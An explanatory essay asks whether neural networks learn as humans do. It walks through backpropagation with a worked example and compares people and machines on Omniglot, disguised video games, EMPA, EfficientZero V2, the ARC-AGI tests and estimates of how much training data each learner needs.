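# Whether neural networks will learn as humans do, and how much must be known about human learning to judge it

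## What is being claimed, and what "learning like a human" can mean

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. For such a program, "learning" means gradually setting these weights by training on examples. The brain's nerve cells inspired the first designs, in work that *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) traces to a 1943 paper by McCulloch and Pitts. People still argue over whether the networks resemble the brain in more than name. Some researchers hold that machines are decades from learning as people do, and some add that nobody can judge this until neuroscience explains how people learn.

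Michael I. Jordan, a leading machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Lee Gomes (2014) in an *IEEE Spectrum* interview, *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*, that neuroscience would need "decades or even hundreds of years" to understand the brain's deep principles. He granted that there was progress at the lowest levels, but he thought that researchers studying perception, memory and action had no idea how nerve cells store information or what algorithms they carry out, and that an understanding of the brain therefore could not yet guide the building of intelligent systems. Yet when Gomes asked whether he would ban the brain as a model in computing, he said no: "You should get inspiration from wherever you can get it." He recalled that in the early 1980s the picture of a brain doing many things at once had helped computer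 scientists to break away from machines that carry out one stored instruction after another.

Jordan later complained about the headline but did not disown the words. Bob (2014), a contributor to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, cited the article as another case of inaccurate journalism. The interviewer replied in the comments that he had sent Jordan the edited text and that Jordan had returned it with a few minor corrections.

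### Three claims

It is easy to run three claims together here:

1. Neuroscience is decades from explaining how brains learn.
2. Machines are decades from learning as people do.
3. Machines must be decades away because neuroscience is.

Jordan asserted that neuroscience has decades to go. He drew advice for engineers from this, but gave no date for machines. Asked whether a machine would pass the Turing test (holding a conversation that nobody can tell from a person's) in his lifetime, he predicted "a slow accumulation of capabilities" and probably no single moment at which a new intelligence arrives. The word "decades" comes up again in the interview, but it refers to the time statisticians will need before they can attach honest error margins to conclusions from very large databases.

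Jordan's own account of the history weakens the inference that machines will progress slowly because neuroscience does. He gave it in answers to Reddit readers three weeks before the interview, reprinted in FastML's *Michael Jordan on deep learning*. As a doctoral student he had worked among people who avoided any method that a brain could not carry out. Then the psychologist David Rumelhart dropped that restriction and began to explore backpropagation, a way of correcting weights described below, "and suddenly the systems became much more powerful." If he is right, engineers made one of their largest advances when they stopped requiring their methods to be biologically plausible. But this is a single episode, told by someone who was there, and it does not show whether the same approach will work for every feature of human learning.

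Jordan has kept to the estimate for neuroscience. In a conversation of June 2021, published in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), he thought that a "Newtonian kind of understanding" of the brain might take decades or centuries. In late September 2026, speaking to Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he dismissed as science fiction the view, which he ascribed to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that people have worked out how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon. In 2014, at least, Hinton was more modest. KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014) quotes him as writing that "we are probably a long way from understanding how the brain does this." The two men agreed that the brain was poorly understood, but differed over what the machines had shown. Hinton reasoned from machines to brains, the reverse of the usual direction. He thought the success of deep learning (neural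 networks with many layers, under a name Jordan called a rebranding) lent credibility to the idea that people, too, learn layer upon layer of representation by many small corrections of error.

Others do argue from the brain to the prospects of machines. The most careful version is *Brains and backprop*, an online essay that uses the brain's learning method to help judge how far off human-level AI is. If the brain does not use backpropagation, and still outperforms machines with a laptop's energy use and relatively little data, then engineers probably lack some deep idea. The argument is about probability, and the brain's method is one piece of evidence among others. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* makes a much stronger claim in its title. Its text responds to the old remark that people learned to fly once they stopped imitating birds. It says that the Wright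 brothers did study birds, and that aircraft designers never set out to match a bird, whereas many AI researchers do set out to match a person. Both points are fair, but they support only starting with biology, not the claim that AI is doomed without it.

Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) make a milder case in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, calling for investment in research that joins neuroscience and AI in order to "accelerate progress in AI". One can accept that and still expect AI to make the same progress without neuroscience, only later. At the other end of the debate, *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, argues that much of AI's recent success came from ideas that did not originate in neuroscience.

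The argument that slow progress in neuroscience means slow progress toward machines that learn as people do assumes that nobody can build such a machine without first knowing how people learn. How plausible that assumption is depends on what "as people do" means and on what the machines are doing.

### How an artificial neural network learns

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a nonlinearity, a function whose graph is not a straight line. Without the nonlinearity, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Jordan told Gomes that calling this unit a neuron is "really a cartoon", because the same arithmetic appears in logistic regression, a statistical procedure from the 1950s that had nothing to do with nerve cells.

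Take a unit that estimates the chance of winning from a position in a board game. Its first input, x₁, is 1 if the player holds the centre square and 0 if not. Its second, x₂, is the number of pieces by which the player is ahead. Suppose the weights stand at w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.3, and the player holds the centre and is two pieces up. The weighted sum is

s = 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.0

and the nonlinearity squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

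p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) = 0.73

The unit's estimate is therefore a 73% chance of winning. The player goes on to win, so the right answer was 1. When the right answer is 1, a common measure of the error is −ln p, where p is the estimate. This is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Here it is 0.31.

The next step is to find out how the error responds to each weight. Differentiating −ln p with respect to weight wᵢ gives −(1 − p) × xᵢ. The slope is negative wherever the input is positive, so a small increase in the weight lowers the error. The learning rule, the procedure that says how each weight changes after an experience, is to take a small step down the slope:

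change in wᵢ = η × (1 − p) × xᵢ

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With η at 0.5, the first weight rises by 0.5 × 0.27 × 1, or about 0.13, to 0.53. The second rises by twice as much, because its input was twice as large, and ends at 0.57. For the same position the unit now gives p = 0.84, and the error has dropped from 0.31 to 0.17. Had the player lost, the factor (1 − p) would have been (0 − p) and both weights would have gone down.

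Training consists of a great many updates like this one. This update also changes the network's estimates for positions that have not come up. For example, with the centre held and the pieces level, the estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.63. This is how a network generalises from its training examples. The same effect means that training on something new can damage an old skill, because both depend on the same weights.

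In a network with several layers, only the last unit's output can be compared with a right answer, so it is unclear which of the middle units' weights should change, and in which direction. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation solves it by working backwards from the output, layer by layer, and computing how much each weight contributed to the error. It is efficient because it applies the chain rule of calculus in an order that avoids repeating calculations, so one backward pass gives the slope of the error for every weight in the network. Whether a brain could do anything of the kind has long been disputed.

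The brain's counterpart to a weight is the synapse, the junction through which one nerve cell affects another. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, gives round figures of 100 billion nerve cells and 100 trillion synapses for a human brain, or about a thousand synapses per cell. The strength of a synapse can change with experience. Neuroscientists call this synaptic plasticity, and most of them think it is a main physical basis of learning. But the match between weight and synapse is a hypothesis. Jordan asked whether a small change in synaptic strength is really all there is to learning, and answered that nobody knew. He also listed features of real nerve cells that the artificial units of the time lacked, including spikes (the brief electrical pulses by which cells signal) and dendrites (the branches on which they receive signals).

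Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training for the language models behind today's chatbots. The model receives a passage from a very large body of text and predicts what comes next. The text itself supplies the right answer, and the error is used to update all the weights at once, with the kind of update worked out above. One of Jordan's complaints in 2014, that neural networks needed large amounts of labelled data, is therefore partly out of date, because pretraining still needs large amounts of data but nobody has to label it.

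In-context learning happens after training, when someone is using the model. A user can type in the rules of an unfamiliar game, with a few sample moves, and the model's replies will adapt to them even though its weights haven't changed. The adaptation lasts as long as the rules and examples remain in the model's input. A new conversation starts from the same weights, so the user has to supply the rules again.

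How much data a language model needs to learn a game depends on whether we count only the handful of examples in its input or also all the text it was pretrained on. The same problem arises with people, since an adult who picks up a game in ten minutes has years of experience with other games and a brain shaped by evolution. A learner's prior is whatever it brings to a task before seeing any of the task's data, whether built in or learned earlier. Comparisons of people with machines easily go wrong when they leave out the prior.

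### Results, behaviour and mechanism

"Learning like a human" can mean that a machine ends up able to do what people can do, that it behaves as people do while it is learning, or that it learns by the same internal process. Suppose somebody invents a board game that no person has played and no training text describes, then teaches it to a group of people and to a machine.

If learning like a human means achieving the same results, performance is enough to judge it. The machine and the person could each learn a game for as long as they like, then play each other. We would also check that the machine makes legal moves and handles odd positions as well as ordinary ones. If they won equally often, they would count as equals, even if the machine had needed ten million practice games and the person twenty. Much commercial interest is only in results, since an employer may not care how a worker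 learned the job.

Behaviour while learning takes more measuring. One measure is sample efficiency, the number of games each learner needs to reach a given standard. Another is how well each plays the first game after spending a month on a different one. A third is how well each plays when the board grows by two rows or one rule changes, so that only part of the old skill applies. A fourth is whether the learner, when nobody sets the exercises, finds out which positions it plays badly and practises those. A machine can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a language model that plays decently after reading a page of rules looks very sample-efficient, but it may look much less human a month later, when it no longer has the page.

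Psychologists can run all of these tests without examining the brain or having a theory of synapses. They can time people, count their mistakes and test them again after a delay, and they can do the same with a machine.

To judge whether a machine learns by the same mechanism as a human, a researcher would want to know which synapses change after a lost game, in which direction, and what signal directs the change, and then compare these with the machine's learning rule. Equal scores and learning curves of the same shape cannot settle the matter, because different rules can produce them. Even similar patterns of activity in a brain and a network are inconclusive, because two systems might arrive at the same pattern in different ways. The best evidence would come from blocking a particular kind of synaptic change in an animal, removing the corresponding step from the machine, and seeing whether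 both fail in the same way.

A model from Dartmouth College, MIT and Stony Brook University is an example of partial evidence. The team based it on the anatomy and chemistry of the circuits that link the cortex with the striatum, a deeper region that helps to select actions and to learn from feedback. They then gave it a task that macaque monkeys had learned years before, sorting patterns of dots into two categories. Technology Networks' *Computational Model of the Brain Matches Animals in Learning* reports that the model was not trained on data from the animals, yet it learned the task with almost the same erratic progress and with similar neural activity. It also contained a group of simulated cells that predicted the wrong answer and grew stronger as learning went on. Hodžić's *Computational model discovers new types of neurons hidden in decade-old dataset* reports that the researchers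 re-examined the monkeys' recordings and found the same signal, which they had overlooked.

The erratic progress is evidence about behaviour, and the odd group of cells is evidence about mechanism. The cells are stronger evidence than an ordinary resemblance would be, because nobody had known to build them in. But the evidence still comes from one simple task, and correctly predicting which cells become active does not establish that the model's synapses change by the same rule as a monkey's. Judged by results, sorting dots into two categories is not impressive, and an ordinary neural network can also learn to categorise, though it would do so "using other machinery", as Hodžić puts it.

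## Experiments that give people and machines the same new task

People can learn some categories from a single example. Someone who has seen one Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle ridden standing up, can usually pick out another among similar-looking machines. Researchers call this few-shot learning, and critics have complained for decades that neural networks are bad at it. A fair test of people against networks needs a task that is new to both.

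In an influential 2015 study in *Science*, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum had people and programs learn unfamiliar, handwritten foreign characters from a collection called Omniglot after seeing each character once. The team's own program, which was not a neural network, treated a character as the result of a short drawing procedure and looked for the procedure that best explained the example. It could do this because it started with knowledge of how people form characters from pen strokes. In a 2017 article, "Building machines that learn and think like people", Lake, Tenenbaum, Tomer Ullman and Samuel Gershman argued more generally that people learn quickly largely because they start with a working understanding of objects, causes and other people's intentions, and that machines would need something similar.

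If that is right, people should learn much more slowly when what they know no longer applies. Researchers can test this with a game in which that knowledge is useless, since they can't temporarily remove the knowledge itself.

### Video games with the clues removed

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) gave people and machines the same small platform game. The player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then made versions that looked or behaved differently but kept the same underlying structure and shortest route. They gave each version to a new group of 120 people recruited online, and told them only to finish as fast as they could using the arrow keys.

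| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures that disguise platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for the dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Disguised platforms and ladders that also differ from one another | 7.6 | 14.8 |
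| Plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual clues hidden together | 20 | 40 |

In the original, nearly everybody fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Decoys hurt performance more than any other single change, which suggests that recognising a key matters less than the more basic expectation that anything that stands out from the background is worth a visit. In the last version many people gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep them playing. The 20-minute average is too low if the slowest players quit.

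As a control, Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns from rewards, on the same kinds of disguise. They used a smaller game because the larger one was too hard for any such agent. The agent began with no knowledge of the world and took about 4 million key presses to finish. Hiding the objects' meanings, adding decoys and disguising the platforms made no significant difference to its performance, but it took nearly twice as long when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The researchers attributed this to its convolutional network, whose design tends to treat similar patterns similarly.

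People in all eight groups presumably learned in the same way, so the elevenfold difference between the fastest group and the slowest came from how far their priors applied. But priors may not account for the whole human advantage. On the smaller game, with its pictures intact, people finished in just under a minute and about 3,000 key presses. At that rate, 20 minutes comes to roughly 60,000 presses, still far below the agent's 4 million on an easier game. Some of that gap must come from knowledge that the disguises left intact, since the players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a figure left, and that games have goals. A better way of learning may also contribute.

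Priors can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random came across hidden rewards on the way and collected almost four times as much as the people did.

### Building the knowledge in

Tenenbaum and Gershman next tried giving a machine the kind of knowledge they believed people have. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) compared 300 people with a program called EMPA on 90 simple video games. Twenty people played each game. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, with the colours reassigned for each player, so nobody could guess from an object's appearance that it was a key or a monster. The instructions covered the available keyboard keys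 and told players to work out the rest.

EMPA receives a list of the objects and their positions, so it doesn't need a neural network that learns to see. It searches for a description of the game, written in a small programming language, that would produce what it has observed. A description states how each type of object moves, what happens when two types touch, and what wins or loses the game. With only ten types of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions. EMPA initially treats them all as equally likely, then gives more weight to those that explain the evidence. It chooses what to try next on the same basis. If it hasn't yet observed the player touching a green block, it plans a route to one to find out what happens.

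To compare speeds, Tsividis and colleagues defined learning efficiency as

κ = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

In a game called Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, so its κ was at least 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. Double DQN, a neural network that learns from rewards and starts from scratch, needed 250,000 steps for the first two levels and never finished the others. Even ignoring its later steps, its κ was 2/5 × 2/250,000, or 0.0000032, about 1,600 times lower. Across all 90 games, EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67.

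The team then ran ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. When they replaced EMPA's planned exploration with largely random moves, it failed badly on games where a player must do several things in order before getting any reward. EMPA therefore needed both knowledge of objects and a way of using that knowledge to choose what to find out.

How far the result generalizes depends on the language in which the games are written. All 90 games use the same small language as EMPA's descriptions, so the true rules of a game were almost always among those EMPA searched. Its starting odds were equal, so most of its bias came from the limits on what the language could express. People had no guarantee that the true rules were among those they considered, and they also had to identify the objects by sight. The researchers left open whether the approach would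 work in a world that fits its language less well, and they said that a system with less built-in structure might one day learn as fast.

### Learning faster without the knowledge

Three years later a neural network came close to doing so on some games. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, tested their agent on Atari 100k, a set of 26 classic video games that allows about two hours of play on each. The agent starts each game knowing nothing about it. From the screen images it learns an internal model that predicts the next state and the reward, tries out sequences of moves inside that model, and trains itself to prefer the moves that turned out best there. To learn more from each minute of play, it also goes back over old experience and uses its improved model to re-estimate how good each past position was.

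The usual score sets random play at 0 and a human reference player at 1:

score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43, with a median of 1.29. The average overstates its typical performance because two games, Breakout and Demon Attack, supply more than two-fifths of the total. In Breakout, where the player bats a ball at a wall of bricks, the agent scored 400 points, compared with 30.5 for the human and 1.7 for random play, which gives a normalized score of 13.8. The agent beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games. On Private Eye, a detective game in which points are rare, it scored 99.8 and the human player scored 69,571. On Freeway, where a chicken must cross ten lanes of traffic to earn a single point, it scored zero, no better than chance. Limited play cannot fully explain the Freeway result, because several older agents scored over 20 there with the same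 amount of play.

An agent that learns from rewards has little to learn from until it gets one, whereas a person who sees a chicken beside a road will probably try crossing. The human prior that Dubey and colleagues identified would probably help most before the first reward, and EfficientZero V2 has no substitute for it.

The comparison with people is also less controlled than in the EMPA study, because Wang and colleagues took the human scores from earlier published work instead of giving new players the same two hours. MuZero, the earlier agent this one is based on, did have the same amount of play, so the two machines can be compared more closely. MuZero had a median of 0.23, and the designers raised that more than fivefold without building in any knowledge of keys, doors or gravity. So better training procedures can also make learning faster, at least in games that award points often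 enough to learn from.

### New combinations of known parts

Learning speed is only one of the long-standing criticisms of neural networks. A child who learns what "skip" means can follow "skip twice" or "skip all the way to the door" without practising either. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack this ability to combine known parts by rule, and so are not a workable model of the human mind. The dispute has continued since, and in 2018 Lake and Marco Baroni were among those who found that the networks of the time still had trouble with new combinations.

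In 2023 the same two researchers reported an experiment that suggested the opposite. Irie and Lake (2024) describe the training in *Neural networks that overcome classic challenges through practice*. A network went through many short lessons, called episodes. One episode might define "skip" as A and "jump" as B, show that "jump twice" gives B B, and then ask for "skip twice", which should give A A. In the next episode "jump" might mean C, so "jump twice" would give C C. Because the meanings changed each time, memorising that "jump" is B didn't help. The network could improve only by getting better at reading the definitions in each episode and combining them.

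The researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. In symbols, training adjusts the weights θ to raise

p_θ(target answers | demonstrations, questions)

over all the episodes. Once training is over, the network handles a new set of words by in-context learning. Earlier teams had used similar lessons to teach networks to classify images from a few labelled examples, which is how neural networks came to take on the sort of task that Omniglot set.

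Irie and Lake argue from such cases that ordinary training gives a network neither an incentive to acquire the skill that critics later test nor any opportunity to practise it. The choice of lessons can provide both. The network in the 2023 experiment was a transformer, the standard design behind today's language models, with no special machinery for symbols. Its success is strong evidence against the claim that such a design cannot learn to combine parts by rule. It is much weaker evidence that people acquire the skill in the same way, because the network learned from thousands of miniature languages written by a researcher, and toddlers receive no such lessons.

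Irie and Lake knew of no successful network of this kind trained on experience like a child's, and they call it an open question whether children's surroundings offer suitable incentives and practice. They also warn that a network trained in this way will probably fail on problems very different from those in its training. These admissions deserve some weight because they count against Irie and Lake's own case. An outside assessment would still be useful, since Lake took part in both the experiment and the review.

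This result bears on the argument about priors and learning rules, because ordinary slow adjustment of weights during training produced a prior that let the network learn a new vocabulary from a few lines during the test.

### The ARC tests

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), in which memorised skills would help as little as possible. It consists of puzzles on coloured grids. A puzzle in this style might show three pairs of grids. In each pair, the first grid contains several shapes, one of which has a hole in it, and the second grid is the same except that the hole is yellow. The solver then gets a new grid in which two shapes have holes, and must draw the matching second grid. Solvers have to infer the rule from the examples,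 which most people find easy, and the next puzzle has a different rule.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people need about 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first set and about 300 seconds for one from its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Machines improved slowly on the first set and then fast. The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of it, and the best competition entry in 2024 solved 53.5%. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that, as of May 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 model solved 53% of the first set and 3% of the second, and that the 3% score is too low to distinguish from luck. By March 2026, frontier models were close to human scores on the first set, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

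The Foundation suspects that some of this progress came from training on similar puzzles. Each puzzle is unique, so a model cannot look up the answer, but a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After enough of this, even a new puzzle closely resembles one used in training. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 model reasoned about colours using the numbers that encode them in ARC files, although nobody had given it that code. Its training data must have included ARC material, but the test does not show how much this raised its score.

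The third version, released in March 2026, replaces puzzles with games. Each game fills a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at least six levels. A player has at most five action keys, an undo key and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or says what counts as winning. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, list some of the rules of one game, which goes by the code BP35:

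- If the player presses left and the cell to the left is clear, the figure moves one cell left.
- If a solid block is in the way, it stays where it is.
- If gravity points up and the cell above is clear, the figure moves up.
- If the player clicks a green support, the support disappears.

Each rule is simple. The hard part is discovering that gravity points up and that green things respond to clicks, then working out that removing a support above the figure should send it upwards.

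Human performance is the standard for comparison. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished all of it. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means that some people can finish each game, but nobody has shown that a typical person can finish every game. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people and machines received the same instructions, and neither was told that this was an ARC test.

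The score counts actions as well as wins. If a machine takes *a* actions on a level and the human baseline is *h*, the machine earns

min(1.15, h/a)²

for that level. A machine that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 therefore earns 25%, and one that needs 100 earns 1%. Blind searching scores almost nothing even when it succeeds. Later levels, which call on rules learned in earlier ones, count for more. The baseline comes only from people who completed the level, so it describes successful players and leaves out those who got stuck.

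At the launch, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, both on games that the organisers had not published. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and manages what it remembers. The 62.7% came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, so this is the figure to use when comparing Astra with its rivals. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own model. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories.

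It isn't obvious which harness gives the fairer comparison with a person, but the Provider Adapter may be the closer match, because human players keep their memory between moves instead of starting afresh from a page of notes. With that harness and its highest reasoning setting, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games, and it acknowledges that Astra has passed human parity on this measure. The underlying model was the same with both harnesses, so changing only how it kept track of the game made a difference of more than 35 points.

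### What a high score can show

Judged by results, the frontier models have caught up with people on these games. The action counts measure sample efficiency, so they also give some evidence about behaviour during learning. Astra had an enormous amount of pretraining, which a sceptic could object to, but adults also come to the games with a large prior, so the same objection would rule them out too.

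How closely prior knowledge or practice resembles the test matters more. People also bring general knowledge about objects and games. Practice on thousands of imitation ARC games would be closer to cramming, and a high score would then be weaker evidence of learning from scratch. The Foundation tried to guard against this by keeping most of its games private, making them unlike the public ones, and rejecting pairs that a single short program could solve. These precautions make memorised solutions unlikely, but they cannot rule out training on many games in the same general style, which could not be detected from a score or an action count.

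Liu and colleagues asked 64 people to think aloud while playing the 25 public games, which yielded 144 successful runs, and compared these with the published reasoning of language models on the same games. People drew on familiar things in about 26% of their runs. One player took an object in BP35 for a teleport pipe from the *Mario* games, then dropped the idea when it didn't behave like one. The models also drew on familiar things in about 22% of their successful runs, for example by comparing one game to peg solitaire. People recognised 4% of rules before the rules first took effect. The figure for the models ranged from 7% to 11%, so their prior knowledge seems to have been at least as useful for guessing ahead.

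Half of the successful human runs included a rough description of a rule, such as that an enemy "follows" the player, without specifying how far behind. Only 14% of the models' successful runs did. People also explored without a particular idea to test more often than the models did.

This contrast is easy to overstate. The people spoke, while the models wrote records inside harnesses, one of which exists to build exact, runnable models of a game. That difference alone would produce more numbers and fewer rough sketches from the models. The human sample also contains only successful runs, and another language model did most of the sorting, although the researchers checked samples of its work and found few errors.

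None of these experiments shows how people or models learn the task. A model in the ARC tests adapts in context, without changing its weights, whereas a person who plays for eight minutes probably changes some synapses. The games are also played in only one sitting, so they cannot show whether the person or the model would still know the rules a week later.

A better test of behaviour would give people and models the same disguised platform game. Liu and colleagues call for new games whose rules contradict familiar expectations and become clear only as evidence builds up. If people and models slowed down by similar amounts on the same games, that would be better evidence that they learn alike than equal scores on games where their expectations are right.

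## How much data people and machines need

The models that caught up with people on the ARC games were trained on an enormous amount of text before they played. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) compares that text with the language a person takes in while growing up. Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, doubts that machines have become much quicker learners in recent years. He thinks companies have improved them mainly by adding more and better data.

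His count starts from about 2,000 words an hour, heard or read. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to 11.7 million words a year and 210 million by the age of 18, which he rounds to 200 million. He puts the training of a frontier model at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Taking 10 trillion and 100 trillion as examples:

10 trillion / 200 million = 50,000

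100 trillion / 200 million = 500,000

Patel calls the gap "close to a million fold". A gap that large would require a training corpus of 200 trillion tokens. Meta reported about 15 trillion for Llama 3.1 and Alibaba about 36 trillion for Qwen 3, so the ratios are about 75,000 and 180,000, respectively.

The estimate of how many words people hear is rough too. Home recordings suggest that small children hear only a few million words a year from adults, well below Patel's rate. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) uses a figure of about 50 million words by the age of five. According to several studies it cites, children of that age process grammar much as adults do. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children can acquire language from less than 100 million words and that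 large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times more. The corpora in the previous paragraph are even larger.

None of this matters much to a ratio in the tens of thousands. The difference in what the two learners end up knowing matters more. A frontier model has learned dozens of languages, a good deal of medicine and law, and most of the programming libraries in common use from its reading. No 18-year-old knows all that. Because the ratio compares only what each learner consumed, it overstates the difference in sample efficiency, and nobody can tell from the word counts by how much.

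### What the senses add

A child's words also come with sights, sounds and things to touch, while much of a language model's training is text alone. Counting the sensory data can reverse the comparison. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and recordings that Koch and colleagues made from guinea-pig retinas in 2006 suggest that a fibre carries roughly 10 bits a second on average. The two eyes see nearly the same scene, so suppose that the second adds only a fifth to what the first sends. A child is awake for about 200 million seconds before turning 12, which gives

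1,000,000 × 10 × 1.2 × 200,000,000 = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

A corpus of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits of information, assuming about four characters per token and one bit per character. The figure per character is low because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before. The eyes deliver about 15 times as much information. If we instead count the 16 bits that a computer uses to store each token, the ratio drops to about four.

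Patel reaches a very different figure, estimating that all the senses together supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If the total is 100 billion, a text corpus of 10 trillion tokens is still 100 times larger. The two estimates differ mainly in how much they compress the sensory data. A child who looks at a kitchen wall for ten minutes receives billions of bits through the optic nerves, but very few of them carry new information. There is no agreed way to subtract the repetition. A complete count would also have to include the images and video that frontier models now train on.

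Patel's better reply is that blind or deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. If vision supplies 99% of the incoming bits, as some estimates suggest, a child born blind receives about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits by age 12, roughly a seventh of the text corpus, and still learns to talk and reason. So the quantity of visual data can't be what makes people learn quickly. The senses may still matter. A blind child learns about objects by handling them, and touch may teach much of what sight would have taught, with far fewer bits. Deafblind people are harder to explain if rich sensory data is essential, although Helen Keller, the best-known example, could see and hear until she was 19 months old.

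Patel's argument from deaf people is weaker. He says that those who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, but he gives no figure for how much language they get from signed conversation, which is as much a source of language as spoken conversation.

### What evolution could have passed on

Some would count evolution toward the data humans need, as a very long round of pretraining whose results a baby inherits. The size of the genome limits how much information this could be. The genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter carries 2 bits and the total is 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a byte per letter.) Patel guesses that a frontier model has about 5 trillion weights, which at two bytes each take up 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times as much as the genome holds. A brain with 100 trillion synapses has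 about 17,000 synapses for each bit in the genome.

The genome therefore cannot contain a list of synaptic strengths. It could hold a small language model, since the 124 million weights of GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, take up a quarter of a gigabyte. But much of the genome concerns the rest of the body or has no known function. Patel points out that only 1 or 2% of it codes for proteins. That figure makes the limit look tighter than it is, because some of the other DNA controls when and where cells use those proteins.

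A genome can hold only a limited amount of information, so it passes on instructions for growing a brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* presents it as one reason animals need so little data. The instructions that fit in the genome grow circuits that can do complicated things with little experience, such as building a spider's web without studying a large number of others.

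A small amount of built-in knowledge can greatly reduce the data a system needs. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so what it learns in one part of the image also applies in the others. An engineer can write that rule in a line or two. EMPA, the game-playing program that came close to human efficiency on most of its 90 games, also relied on a small body of built-in knowledge.

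Patel accepts part of this. He thinks evolution probably found good settings for the learning process and good goals for it to pursue, but that the equivalent of training the weights still happens within one lifetime. Genome size is strong evidence that evolution did not do the pretraining in anything like the way a company does, but it puts no useful limit on how much data the inherited recipe saves. The Transmitter's essay suggests building a bottleneck like the genome's into artificial networks so that they need less data, which would be one way to estimate that saving.

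### Driving lessons and other new skills

Patel also gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Before the first lesson, the teenager already knows how objects move, what pedestrians tend to do and what a red light means. To account for this, Patel counts all 16 years of the teenager's life. Even then, he says, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least three or four orders of magnitude more data.

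A rough check supports him for Tesla but not for Waymo. Sixteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 93,000 hours. Waymo's cars have driven some 200 million miles on public roads without a human driver. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 6.7 million hours, or about 70 times the teenager's waking hours. Tesla's customers have covered around 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, which at the same speed is 330 million hours, or about 3,600 times the teenager's. Mileage is only a rough measure of training data, because a company doesn't have to train on every mile it records, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Counting the teenager's whole waking life, rather than the driving lessons alone, makes both ratios more than 4,000 times smaller.

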